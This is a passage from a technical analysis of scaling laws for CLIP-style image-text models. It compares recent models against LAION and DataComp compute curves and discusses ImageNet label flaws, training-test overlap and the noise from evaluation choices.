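All three models do better than the LAION line, SigLIP 2 by almost six points and PE-Core by perhaps as little as half a point. The DataComp curve for CLIP comes within about a point of all three.

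This close match is more useful as a rule of thumb than as a test of the curve. The largest CLIP run in the DataComp grid used 1.1 × 10¹² GFLOPs, while these models all used at least six times as much, and PE-Core used at least 80 times as much. They were also trained with different methods and on different data, which is private for SigLIP 2. A curve that predicted too little error for models trained on DataComp could still fit models trained on better data. The comparison does suggest that if a new model's error is well below the DataComp curve, its training recipe is worth checking.

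The LAION line has no error floor, so it catches up with the DataComp curve as compute grows and would eventually pass it. The DataComp curve has a fitted error floor that limits accuracy to 88.9%. PE-Core's accuracy of 85.4% is below that limit, so it doesn't contradict the fitted floor.

### ImageNet error as a target

As accuracy rises, a growing share of the remaining mistakes comes from flaws in the test's labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although some photographs show several objects and some labels are wrong. ImageNet-ReaL is a newer set of labels for the same images that allows more than one correct answer. Cherti and colleagues scored 19 models on both sets after fine-tuning them on ImageNet's training images. From the weakest model to the strongest, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 88.5% with the original labels and from 87.2% to 90.5% with the new ones. The new labels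 halved the gap between the weakest and strongest models, from 6.6 points to 3.3.

Unlike zero-shot models, these models had learned ImageNet's labelling habits from its training set. Fine-tuning raised H/14 from 78.0% to 87.6%, so nearly half of its zero-shot mistakes involve images that its encoder can learn to classify. For instance, the zero-shot model may not know where ImageNet draws the boundary between two similar classes. A scaling law for zero-shot error therefore partly measures how well the class names convey what the labels mean.

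Overlap between training and test images is a smaller concern for the LAION forecasts. Cherti and colleagues found copies of about 1% of ImageNet's test images in LAION-400M. If H/14 had memorised all of these images and would otherwise have missed 22% of them, its error rate on the rest, the overlap would have raised its accuracy by about 0.2 points. This estimate doesn't cover the private datasets used to train several of the newest models.

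The shrinking range is harder to avoid. On the LAION line, doubling the compute removes about 7% of the error, so the gain in points shrinks as the error falls. The gain was 3.2 points for the smallest run of 2022 and 1.6 points for H/14, and it would be 1.1 points at PE-Core's error rate. With DataComp's floor of 0.111, it would be only about half a point there. Differences of that size are hard to tell from the effects of evaluation choices. Wortsman reports that other prompts raised G/14 from 80.1% to 80.3%, and that slightly larger images with a different resizing method gave 80.4%. Retrieval scores are no more exact, as OpenAI's L/14 has 61.1% on MS-COCO in the 2022 study and 60.0% in the 2025 one.

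Other tests can still distinguish between large models, but their scores don't all change in the same direction. From H/14 to G/14, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on ImageNet and by 10.1 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because earlier models got them wrong. It fell by 1.3 points on handwritten digits and by 0.7 points on SUN397, a test of recognising places, and even an accurate forecast of ImageNet error would not have predicted these declines.
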